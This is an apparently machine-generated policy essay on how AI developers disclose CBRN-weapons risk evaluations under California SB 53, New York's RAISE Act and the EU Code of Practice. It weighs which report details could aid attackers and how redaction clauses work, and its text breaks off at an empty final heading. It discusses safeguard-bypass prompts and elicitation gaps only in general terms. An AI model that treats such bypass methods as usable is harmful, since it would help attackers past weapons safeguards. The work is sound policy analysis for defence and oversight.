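# Information hazards in legally required disclosure of AI weapons-risk assessments

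## What the three regimes require developers to report

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. People have long worried about such hazards in scientific publishing, where a paper on how a disease spreads can inform both doctors and people who want to spread it. California, New York and the European Union have each set rules under which developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models report how they assess the risk that a model helps someone build or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The same worry now applies to these reports, because part of what goes into an assessment could help someone build or release such a weapon.

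The large developers were publishing safety documents before any law required them to. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), but said that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and gave this as its reason for making reporting compulsory. New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies much of the Californian text word for word. The EU uses a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document under a binding law, the AI Act.

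### How developers test a model for weapons risk

A weapons evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone create or release a CBRN weapon. It measures uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available sources. A model that recites a textbook gives close to none. Developers usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, for what purpose, and by which steps. They then choose tests relevant to those steps.

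Most tests are one of four kinds. In a question benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions, on laboratory practice for instance, and the tester grades the answers against a key and often compares the score with those of human specialists. In an agent task, the tester gives the model software tools and a multi-step job, often a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and checks how far the model gets. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model and judge whether that help would be useful in practice. In a trial with human participants, researchers randomly assign people to attempt the same task with or without the model, and the difference between the two groups' results directly estimates uplift. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat but provide little evidence of whether someone could do the work. Human trials provide better evidence of this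 but are slow and expensive.

The EU Code lists all four as suitable methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's plain-language guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code also lists simulations, and proxy tests that stand in for material too restricted to use directly.

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability or because the testers' elicitation was weak. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability during a test with techniques such as better prompts, extra training or more tools, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is. Results also depend on safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training and filters. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model can do, while testing with them on shows what a user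 could get out of it. The developer compares the results with a threshold it has set in advance and decides what protection the model needs before release.

### Who must report

Both states define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Both also define a *large* frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

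The revenue threshold matters for weapons risk because only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, it has to publish only basic facts: a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A well-funded company with modest sales could therefore release a very big model in either state without publishing anything about weapons, although it would still have to report serious incidents and could not lawfully mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

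New York's Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it can apply to developers headquartered elsewhere. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

In the EU, the duties on weapons risk apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must assess and reduce that risk whether or not they sign the Code. Signing is one way to show that they do, but they may use another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. An appendix to the safety and security chapter lists risks that every signatory must examine,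 including CBRN weapons.

The two states cover weapons risk in almost identical definitions of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident in which the model does one of three things. The one that concerns weapons is "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The others are committing cyberattacks or serious crimes unsupervised, and escaping human control. Some commentary, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, wrongly lists the casualty figure and the weapons assistance as separate alternatives, whereas the statute requires both together.

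The definition also excludes risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this type. This exclusion roughly writes the idea of uplift into law. To determine whether a model falls under the definition, a developer has to compare the model's answers with what is already in libraries and on the open web, and a thorough comparison effectively records what those public sources lack.

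### The documents and their readers

The table lists what each regime requires, based on the two statutes and artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Code. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The DFS office is the unit within New York's Department of Financial Services that administers the RAISE Act. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

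| Document | Regime | When it is due | Reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework: how the developer manages catastrophic risk | California, New York | Standing document; yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public |
| Safety and Security Framework: the Code's equivalent | EU Code | To the regulator within five business days of the developer confirming it | Both: AI Office in full, public in summary where needed to reduce risk |
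| Transparency report, with a large developer's summaries of its risk assessments | California, New York | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Public |
| Model Report: detailed risk report on one model | EU Code | Before release, with updates as risks change | Both: AI Office, and public in summary where needed to reduce risk |
| Internal-use summary: assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | California, New York | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Regulator: Cal OES or the DFS office, in confidence |
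| Critical safety incident report | California | Within 15 days of discovery | Regulator: Cal OES |
| Critical safety incident report | New York | Within 72 hours of establishing the incident, or of having facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Regulator: DFS office |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | California, New York | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Serious incident report | EU Code | By severity; two days where critical infrastructure is affected | Regulators |
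| Disclosure statement: ownership and contacts | New York | Before operating in the state; renewed every two years or on a material change | Regulator: DFS office, which publishes a list of the filers |

Most of what the public learns about weapons risk in the two states will come from the transparency report, for which the statutes set a low minimum. A large developer must provide "summaries" of its assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. Neither statute requires it to name a test or publish a score. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum lists testing disclosure and annual outside audits among the SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 omits. Developers may include the summaries in a longer document, such as the system card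 that many already publish with a new model. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so outside testers can work on it before any report is due.

The frameworks come earlier in the process. In them, a large developer explains how it defines its danger thresholds, what protections follow when a model crosses one, how it uses third parties, and how it secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. California requires a framework that "describes" how the developer approaches these things, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how it handles them, a small difference in wording that could matter. All the published documents can be redacted on grounds that include public safety.

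The EU's Model Report is, on paper, the fullest of these documents. It goes to the regulator before release and covers how the developer identified, analysed and responded to each risk, how the model behaves, and what external evaluators found. In the American states, Cal OES and the DFS office receive summaries about developers' internal use of their own models, but neither statute requires developers to give the regulator a fuller account of a released model than the public gets. A Californian official with a question about a released model's weapons evaluation therefore starts from what the developer has published.

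Incident reports cover harm or loss of control that has already happened. A worrying result in a weapons evaluation is not an incident under either statute, so outsiders learn of it only through the documents described above, if at all.

### Dates, present status and penalties

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

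Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The final text takes effect on 1 January 2027. It matters which version a source describes, because the amended law lacks two provisions of the bill that the legislature passed in 2025: a ban on releasing models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and fines of up to $30 million.

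New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the DFS office review company frameworks, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The office can make rules and may consider new reporting or publication duties, including one requiring companies to send it their frameworks directly. For now, the practical details come from guidance such as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, which gives the filing date for internal-use summaries as 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. Legislators are also considering a "RAISE Act 2.0", which is not yet law. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would impose daily fines, require annual outside safety audits and cover any developer that had spent more than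 $1 billion on its models over three years.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, with powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Congress could still override the states, and SB 53 itself yields wherever federal law preempts it. No attempt at preemption has succeeded yet. The attempts so far are an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers above the same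 10^26 threshold. One clause would keep states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November 2026 one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed changing that clause to let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her party takes control of the House in January, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Wholesale preemption looks less likely than it did in the summer, though any forecast is uncertain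 without the full text of Trahan's proposal.

The penalties differ in scale. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the DFS office can add $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. In both states, the attorney general can seek these penalties when a developer fails to publish or file a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaches its own framework. Both penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties. The EU's fines are for violating the AI Act, not the Code, and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, roughly a hundred times New York's highest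 penalty for a single violation.

All three regimes assume that outsiders should be able to check a developer's claims about dangerous capabilities. To check a claim that a model gives little help with weapons, they need to know what the testers asked, how hard they tried to get the model to help, and where it failed, but these details may also help an attacker.

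## Which details of a weapons evaluation can help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines information hazards broadly enough to include film spoilers as well as bomb designs. His definition also covers the risk from information that has not spread yet but might. He sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of those forms matter for weapons evaluations.

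A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an evaluation report, the correct answer to a question about a dangerous procedure could be a data hazard. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a capable person to work out the details. Sometimes the idea is just that something is possible. A report could create an idea hazard by describing a new way to use a model to get past a known obstacle. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to a dangerous option, even when all the facts about it are already public.

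A disclosure can create an attention hazard even if it reveals no secret. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm and an attacker does not know which would work best, so experts who publish what worries them most shorten the attacker's search. Because a risk assessment is largely a record of what worries experts most, publishing one always carries some attention hazard.

The usual example is an al-Qaeda memo from 1999. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell in 2001, and the newspaper attributed it to Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. According to the memo, the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. This is decent evidence that public alarm can steer a terrorist group's interest, but weaker evidence about the effect of evaluation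 reports, because one man was explaining his own interest, he was reacting to general public warnings, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. The claim that the weapons were easy to make seems to have drawn his attention. A finding that a model lets beginners do expert work is a similar claim, and it is also the finding that the public most needs to hear.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom points out that someone who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and look into it harder. Redacting a single line of a report can therefore show an attacker where to start.

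### Other reasons for secrecy

Bostrom counts harm to anyone as an information hazard, including harm to a company whose rival learns its methods, which he calls an "intellectual property hazard". For weapons evaluations, it is better to treat trade secrets separately from details that could help an attacker. For example, a developer may have spent a lot of money on software that grades answers to laboratory questions. The software would help a competitor but not a poisoner. The developer is free to publish it, and loses little by showing it to an official who must keep it confidential.

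A government decides whether classified information can be released, so a developer cannot release it even if the developer thinks the details are harmless.

Details about weaknesses in safeguards are the most likely to be information hazards, because a prompt that gets a model to answer forbidden questions helps an attacker directly. But the prompt becomes much less useful once the developer fixes the weakness, so the developer has reason to withhold it for months. The developer has reason to withhold a hazardous fact about a pathogen indefinitely, because no fix can make it less useful.

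One detail can fall under several of these headings. A description of the extra training that makes a model better at biology may help both competitors and attackers, and the developer may have done that training with a government laboratory under secrecy rules. The developer can then justify cutting the detail on whichever ground attracts the fewest questions. A reader who sees only that something is missing cannot tell whether the cut protects the public or the company.

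### What each part of a report gives away

The most specific industry guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, drew the guidance from discussions with experts. It sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers: information that can be public, information that should go only to "trusted networks" (government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and a few suppliers), and information that should stay with those directly responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. As a precaution, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

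The table applies this to the seven parts of a typical chemical or biological report. The last column gives the Forum's advice, which it wrote for biology only.

| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | What an honest reader could check | The Forum's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | A plan with the difficult steps marked | Whether the tests match the danger | General question public; full version for trusted networks |
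| Test questions | A list of the problems specialists think important | How hard and how relevant the test is | One example public, with hazardous parts cut; private question sets stay private |
| Model answers | Instructions, where the answers are right | Whether the grading was fair | Hazardous examples for trusted networks or kept private |
| Expert comments on where novices fail | Warnings about mistakes, from people who know | Whether the model helps with the steps that stop people | Detailed interpretation for trusted networks |
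| Elicitation method | A way to get the same performance | Whether a low score reflects weak testing | Trusted networks, with experts divided |
| Scores | Which model to use, and for what | Comparison with experts, thresholds and earlier models | Public at a high level |
| Safeguard gaps | A working way past the protections | Whether the protections hold | Private, with wider sharing once fixed or after a set time |

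How much these details help depends on the attacker. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper on the design of new toxic molecules, separates people into three groups by their resources. Laypeople have no special training or equipment. Committed small groups have some of both, as did Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. States can hire specialists and work for years. Small groups probably gain the most from a careless report, because a state can often rebuild what a redaction hides and a layperson can do little with most technical details. A developer should therefore decide what to cut with small groups in mind, rather than an attacker with unlimited abilities.

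Expert comments on where novices fail are probably the most underrated hazard in the table. Much of the difficulty of laboratory work comes from practical know-how that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. A specialist writes some of it down when explaining to a developer why a beginner's attempt would have failed and whether the model's advice would have prevented the failure. These comments are also the best evidence of uplift, because a model that explains only the easy steps well gives little real help. A developer can publish the experts' overall judgement, and how many of them shared it, without their reasons.

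A test question that names a pathogen and a property someone might want to change is hazardous even without its answer, because it identifies a goal. Other questions, such as one about a failed routine procedure, may be harmless even with their answers. The most hazardous combination to publish is a model's answer with the grader's corrections, because the corrections turn flawed instructions into working ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), prints a sample question with the pathogen blacked out, and a reader can still see roughly how difficult the test is.

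Experts disagree most about elicitation. Many of those the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their methods, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the hours spent, and the general kind of technique, such as giving the model tools. There is a good argument for publishing the methods, since weak elicitation can make a model look safe. The argument for withholding them is strongest for extra training on specialist data, particularly if the model's weights are public, because then anyone who knows the method and has enough computing power can repeat it. The argument is weak for techniques that any researcher in the field already uses.

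A single total score is mostly harmless, but the Frontier Model Forum warns evaluators against drawing attention to models that are both capable and poorly protected, and advises them in some cases not to name the model. Academic researchers can leave out the name, but a developer filing a transparency report or a Model Report cannot, because the document is about one named model.

The Frontier Model Forum also says that the right tier for eight of its eighteen categories can depend on the result. Some of its experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since the testers have found little to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each position is sensible alone, but together they mean that developers publish less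 about dangerous models than about safe ones. The public then learns least about the models that matter most, and an attacker can rank models by how much their developers leave out. A developer could avoid giving this signal by withholding the same categories whatever the result.

Developers had a large part in writing the guidance, which is an obvious weakness. It gives commercial reasons as well as misuse for withholding some material from the public, such as test sets that a company built for itself. An item's placement in one of the Forum's restricted tiers therefore does not by itself show that the item is dangerous.

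### Harmless pieces that become harmful together

Details that are harmless separately can be hazardous together, so a reviewer who checks a report line by line can miss the hazard. Suppose a developer removes the pathogen's name from a sample question, but its safety framework mentions the class of pathogen that concerns it most, a table of scores lists the laboratory techniques it tested, and a contractor's website describes the expertise of the scientists who wrote the questions. A patient reader could combine these details to work out the name and learn which steps the developer considers critical.

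The Frontier Model Forum allows for this in its footnotes. Evaluators may want to keep the precise branch of biology private, describe human participants only in general terms, or shorten the research question if the full version would reveal the threat model. All three items are in the public tier, so the Forum evidently does not consider an item's tier enough to decide whether it is safe to publish.

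Disclosure laws make the problem worse because they require more documents. If different teams redact a developer's framework, transparency reports and European summaries separately, anyone can compare them and find in one what is missing from another. Readers can also compare successive reports. If a developer has published a score for three models in a row and withholds it for the fourth, readers will draw conclusions from the omission.

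An evaluation can help an attacker even if every fact in it is already public. To show that a model adds nothing to the open literature, an assessor has to find the relevant papers, discard the wrong ones and put the rest in order. That is most of the search an attacker would otherwise have to do, and the resulting organised collection may exist nowhere else.

A developer could abuse this argument to withhold everything, because any fact could be the last one an attacker needs. A developer that relies on it should be able to tell someone, in confidence if necessary, which facts combine and what kind of harmful knowledge results.

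### One benchmark at five levels of detail

In a fictional example, a developer tests a new model on 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions. Each describes a failed procedure and asks for the cause and the remedy. Some of the procedures would be useful for making a biological weapon. With its safeguards off, the model answers 62 questions correctly, while human experts average 41. The developer decided beforehand that a score above the expert average would call for stronger safeguards. It could disclose this result at any of five levels, each including the ones before it.

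| Level | What the developer publishes | What it adds for an honest reader | What it adds for an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The conclusion: the model may give expert-level help in the laboratory, so stronger safeguards apply | The decision, with no way to check it | A hint that the model may be useful |
| 2 | The number of questions, both scores and the threshold | The size of the gap, and a comparison with other models | A rough ranking of models |
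| 3 | Who wrote and graded the questions, what conditions the experts worked under, whether safeguards were on, the effort and general kind of elicitation, and one harmless sample question | Most of what is needed to judge whether 62 against 41 means anything | Very little |
| 4 | Scores for each named technique, the experts' comments, the full threat model and the detailed elicitation method | Whether the questions bear on weapons, and whether the total hides a strength | A guide to where the model is reliable and where beginners fail |
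| 5 | Every question, the answer key, the model's answers and the exact prompts | The ability to rerun the test and correct it | Worked solutions to failed procedures, and a tested way to get more |

At level 1 the public has to trust the developer, but at level 2 a reader can estimate the uncertainty in the model's score. If the 100 questions are a random sample of the questions the developer might have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 72%. The expert average of 41% is well below that interval, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The expert average is also uncertain, by an amount that depends on how many experts took part.

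But the reader still can't interpret the experts' score of 41 without knowing the test conditions. If the experts had two minutes a question and no internet access, or answered questions far outside their specialism, the model has beaten a weak baseline. If they worked in their own fields, with a day for the test and any source they liked, the same two scores are alarming. The reader learns these conditions at level 3, and they are of almost no use to an attacker. An attacker also gains little from knowing that the developer ran the model several times per question or had a second group of scientists check the answer key.

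At level 4, the way the developer labels the results affects how much they help an attacker. Suppose the 100 questions fall into four groups of 25, each about a different technique. The model gets 23, 19, 12 and 8 of them right, and the experts get 11, 10, 10 and 10. The model's overall score of 62 doesn't show that it is nearly perfect at one technique and slightly worse than the experts at another. If the developer calls the groups A, B, C and D, everyone can see this pattern but an attacker cannot use it. If the developer names the techniques, an attacker knows when to trust the model and when to look for other help. The developer can therefore publish the group scores without naming the techniques. The public then cannot tell whether group A has anything to do with weapons, so someone else has to check.

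Level 5 allows full replication. Specialists could find wrong entries in the answer key, and a benchmark with ten wrong answers in 100 might give a quite different result once corrected. However, a few qualified people with secure access could find the same errors without the questions being made public. Developers also have an ordinary reason to keep test questions private, since future models may train on them and score well from memory.

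In this example, the public gets most of the benefit from disclosure up to level 3, while most of the hazard comes from the levels beyond it, but other tests would differ. A benchmark made entirely of routine procedures could be safe to publish at level 5. A test that uncovered a new kind of threat might be hazardous even at level 1, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms such a threat.

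### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a dispute of this kind in 2011 and 2012. H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers explaining how they had each modified the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu.

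The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel, for advice. In his *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), the board's acting chair told a Senate committee that the board had unanimously opposed full publication. By a split vote, it recommended publishing redacted papers that gave the general conclusions but left out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members defended this advice, calling it unprecedented in the life sciences and putting the potential harm at an "unusually high magnitude". The advice was not binding. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) explains that the federal government bars publication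 of basic research only when the security concerns justify classifying it.

The plan was to publish redacted papers and send the missing details through a secure channel to health officials and flu researchers, who wanted to watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Nobody managed to build the channel. In February 2012 the World Health Organization called 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under guard. Their report, also in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council volume, listed the obstacles. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, deliver the details to laboratories in many countries, and keep them confidential afterwards. Some participants added that the redactions would not work anyway, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could guess what was missing.

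Restricting the results also raised legal problems. Countries share flu samples under an international agreement that promises them some of the benefits of the research. Gottron and Shea note that some countries might have seen the restriction as a breach and stopped sharing samples. Export controls also made it hard to send the details abroad. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told the broadcaster NPR that the members had learned they could not have a system that gave only some people access.

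The board met again in late March to consider revised papers. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority decided that Fouchier's data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They added that the paper should not include any information that would let someone make such a virus. The six dissenters thought the manuscript was immediately and directly enabling, and doubted that the findings would help disease surveillance soon. Both papers came out in the following months.

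Eighteen specialists had the full text of the paper, access to the scientists in person and a classified briefing, but six of them still disagreed with the other twelve about whether the paper would help an attacker. A developer's staff make similar judgements about evaluation reports, often with less information and a launch date approaching. Labelling removed text "hazardous" is therefore inadequate unless someone also records what the hazard is and who made the judgement.

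Despite this case, restricted disclosure may still work for AI weapons evaluations. The flu details had to reach laboratories all over the world to be useful. The details of a model's weapons evaluation are useful even if only a regulator's reviewers and a few outside testers see them, and that group is much easier to screen. The NSABB had no channel for restricted disclosure in place when it needed one. Even after reversing its advice, it said there was a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive research.

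### A drug-discovery model and a list of poisons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a paper describing how they had changed a machine-learning model, which their company used to design medicines, to favour molecules it predicted to be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, recounts that the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity. Nobody made any of the molecules. The team published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

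The work began with a request to think about misuse. A team member presented it in 2021 at an arms control conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that an invitation to the conference often prompts speakers to consider how someone might misuse their own research. The team had used publicly available data.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" withheld what Bostrom calls a data hazard, the list of molecules, but disclosed an idea hazard, the fact that a drug-design model can easily be made to design toxic molecules. It could hardly have given the warning without disclosing the idea. The redactions would not stop a skilled team from repeating the work, because the data were public and the change needed was small. They would slow down someone who could follow a recipe for a known molecule but could not run the software, and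 such people are more common.

Withholding the list of potential nerve agents also did little harm, because few people had a legitimate use for it, whereas flu researchers needed the mutations for surveillance. However, readers without the list could not check whether the candidates were any good, even if they accepted that the model had produced them quickly. According to the review, nobody had tested the candidates, and if the predictions were mostly wrong, the list would be much less dangerous than it looked. Similarly, when a developer publishes a high score but withholds the answers, readers cannot tell whether the answers would have worked.

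### How good is the evidence of harm?

A sceptic can object that this caution rests on very little evidence. Bostrom explicitly does not try to establish how common or serious information hazards are. The Frontier Model Forum cites no case in which an attacker used a published evaluation. The bird flu papers have been public since 2012, and no known attack has drawn on them. The briefing that intelligence officials gave the board before its second vote supports the sceptic more strongly. Keim testified that it left many members with the impression that the risk of misuse "did not appreciably increase with full publication". The harms of withholding details are also fairly certain, because outsiders miss errors in the tests and a developer with an embarrassing result has a respectable reason for hiding it.

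Part of the reply is that we would expect no known cases yet, even if published details did help attackers. Developers have published detailed weapons evaluations for only a few years. Attackers do not list their sources, and governments may keep what they know about failed plots secret. The risks are also too small to show up in any record but large enough to matter. If publishing a detail raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000, expected deaths would rise by ten a year, and nobody could detect the change by counting attacks. A developer that wrongly judges a detail safe to publish cannot take it back afterward.

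That calculation should not carry much weight alone, because the one in 100,000 is invented and a different figure would give a different answer. The cautious side has a better argument about skill. Gottron and Shea observed that even with the published methods, someone modifying the flu virus would have needed further knowledge and skill. This was a fair reason for calm in 2012, but it is less reassuring if evaluators conclude in their report that a widely available model can supply some of the missing skill, since a reader can take the published details straight to the model. Keim was not reassured even in 2012. He told the senators that the majority had voted to publish while "still troubled", and that the dispute would come back.

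The sceptic is right about many of the details developers might want to cut. Thin evidence doesn't justify hiding how many questions a test had, how long the experts were given or roughly how hard the testers pushed the model, because nobody has plausibly explained how an attacker would use these facts. But it is clear enough how an attacker would use correct answers, named techniques and working ways past the safeguards that waiting for a documented case before withholding them would be reckless.

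## What may be cut from the published documents

In California and New York, developers decide which details of a weapons evaluation are too dangerous to publish, and no official approves the cuts in advance. Section 22757.12(f) of California's SB 53 limits what they can cut, and New York's RAISE Act repeats it. Measure 10.2 of the EU Code is looser.

### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature permits a developer to redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another state or federal law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

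The clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act's transparency section, mainly its frontier AI framework and transparency reports. As Martinez points out in a law-review post, the clause doesn't apply to unpublished documents. Developers therefore have no express right to redact what they send to Cal OES.

Public safety is the ground for redaction that best fits information hazards. The Act doesn't define the term or set a level of risk at which a detail becomes too dangerous to publish. Public safety plainly justifies withholding the answer key to a question about a dangerous procedure. A developer might also try to use it to withhold a model's high score, arguing that high scores attract attackers.

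The cybersecurity ground for withholding information covers the developer's own security, such as how it guards a model's weights. It fits a prompt that gets past refusal training less well, because using the prompt does not require breaking into the developer's systems. Public safety is a better ground for withholding such a prompt.

A developer can invoke national security on its own judgement, since the clause doesn't require the government to have classified the information. The ground for complying with other laws applies when the developer has no choice. It mentions only federal and state law, so a duty of confidentiality under European law would not count.

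The trade-secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets. Developers often license material from outside firms to build and test their models, and Martinez notes that these deals typically include non-disclosure agreements. The trade-secret ground does not cover a contractor's private question set, and a non-disclosure agreement does not count as a law that requires withholding it. To cut the questions, the developer would have to argue that they are dangerous or that publishing them would break trade-secret law.

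The word "necessary" limits some of these grounds more than others. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so redacting a genuine one is almost always necessary to protect it. The clause contains no balancing test, so this holds however useful the information would be to the public. A developer relying on public safety needs some reason to think that publication would make harm more likely, and it should cut no more than it has to. If removing a pathogen's name makes a sample question safe, removing the whole question is unnecessary. Removing a detail that the developer has already published elsewhere is also unnecessary. The Act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes. This favours a narrow reading of exceptions to transparency, although protecting the public is also one of those purposes.

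The clause permits developers to withhold information but does not require them to. A developer that published a working method for bypassing its own safeguards would be reckless but would not violate this clause.

### Explaining a cut without giving it away

The "character" of a redaction is presumably the kind of information removed, and the "justification" is the reason for removing it. In the fictional benchmark with four groups of questions, the developer could write that it had removed the names of the four laboratory techniques because they would show which steps the model performs reliably. Readers would then know what was missing and could judge whether the reason made sense, and an attacker would learn nothing useful.

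The developer has to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense because a detailed explanation can itself create an attention hazard, but developers can easily overuse it. They can almost always write "trade secret" without revealing the secret, and naming a broad category of biological detail rarely helps anyone do harm. A bare "removed for public safety" should be enough only when anything more specific would reveal the sensitive information, but outsiders can't tell when that is the case.

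The clause doesn't require the explanation to appear next to the cut. A developer could put one note at the front of the document, listing the kinds of information it removed and why, without marking the sensitive lines. This would largely prevent redactions from showing attackers where to look. But a single note could also group commercial cuts with safety cuts, and the text doesn't clearly forbid that.

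The five-year retention clause doesn't specify when the five years begin, and it gives no official a right to see the retained text. The attorney general would presumably have to obtain the text through an investigation or a lawsuit.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate copied the clause into section 1421(5) of the RAISE Act, with the same grounds, duty to explain and five-year period. The main difference is that New York requires a framework written "in detail", which affects how much a developer has to include before making cuts.

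A framework might state only that the developer has a threshold for serious biological uplift and reviews it every year. That may be enough in California, because it arguably describes an approach, but it lacks the detail New York requires on how the developer defines the threshold and tests for it. To keep the definition out of a New York framework, the developer would have to redact it on one of the permitted grounds and explain the redaction. Few developers will want to maintain two frameworks, so New York's standard may in practice apply in both states from January 2027.

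The words "in detail" apply only to the framework, not to the summaries in transparency reports.

New York could also tighten the rules without a new statute, because the DFS office "may consider" additional publication requirements. For example, the office could require developers to publish the number of redactions they made on each ground, including commercial ones, without revealing the redacted text. A developer might object that the power to "consider" requirements doesn't include the power to impose them.

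### The EU's public summaries

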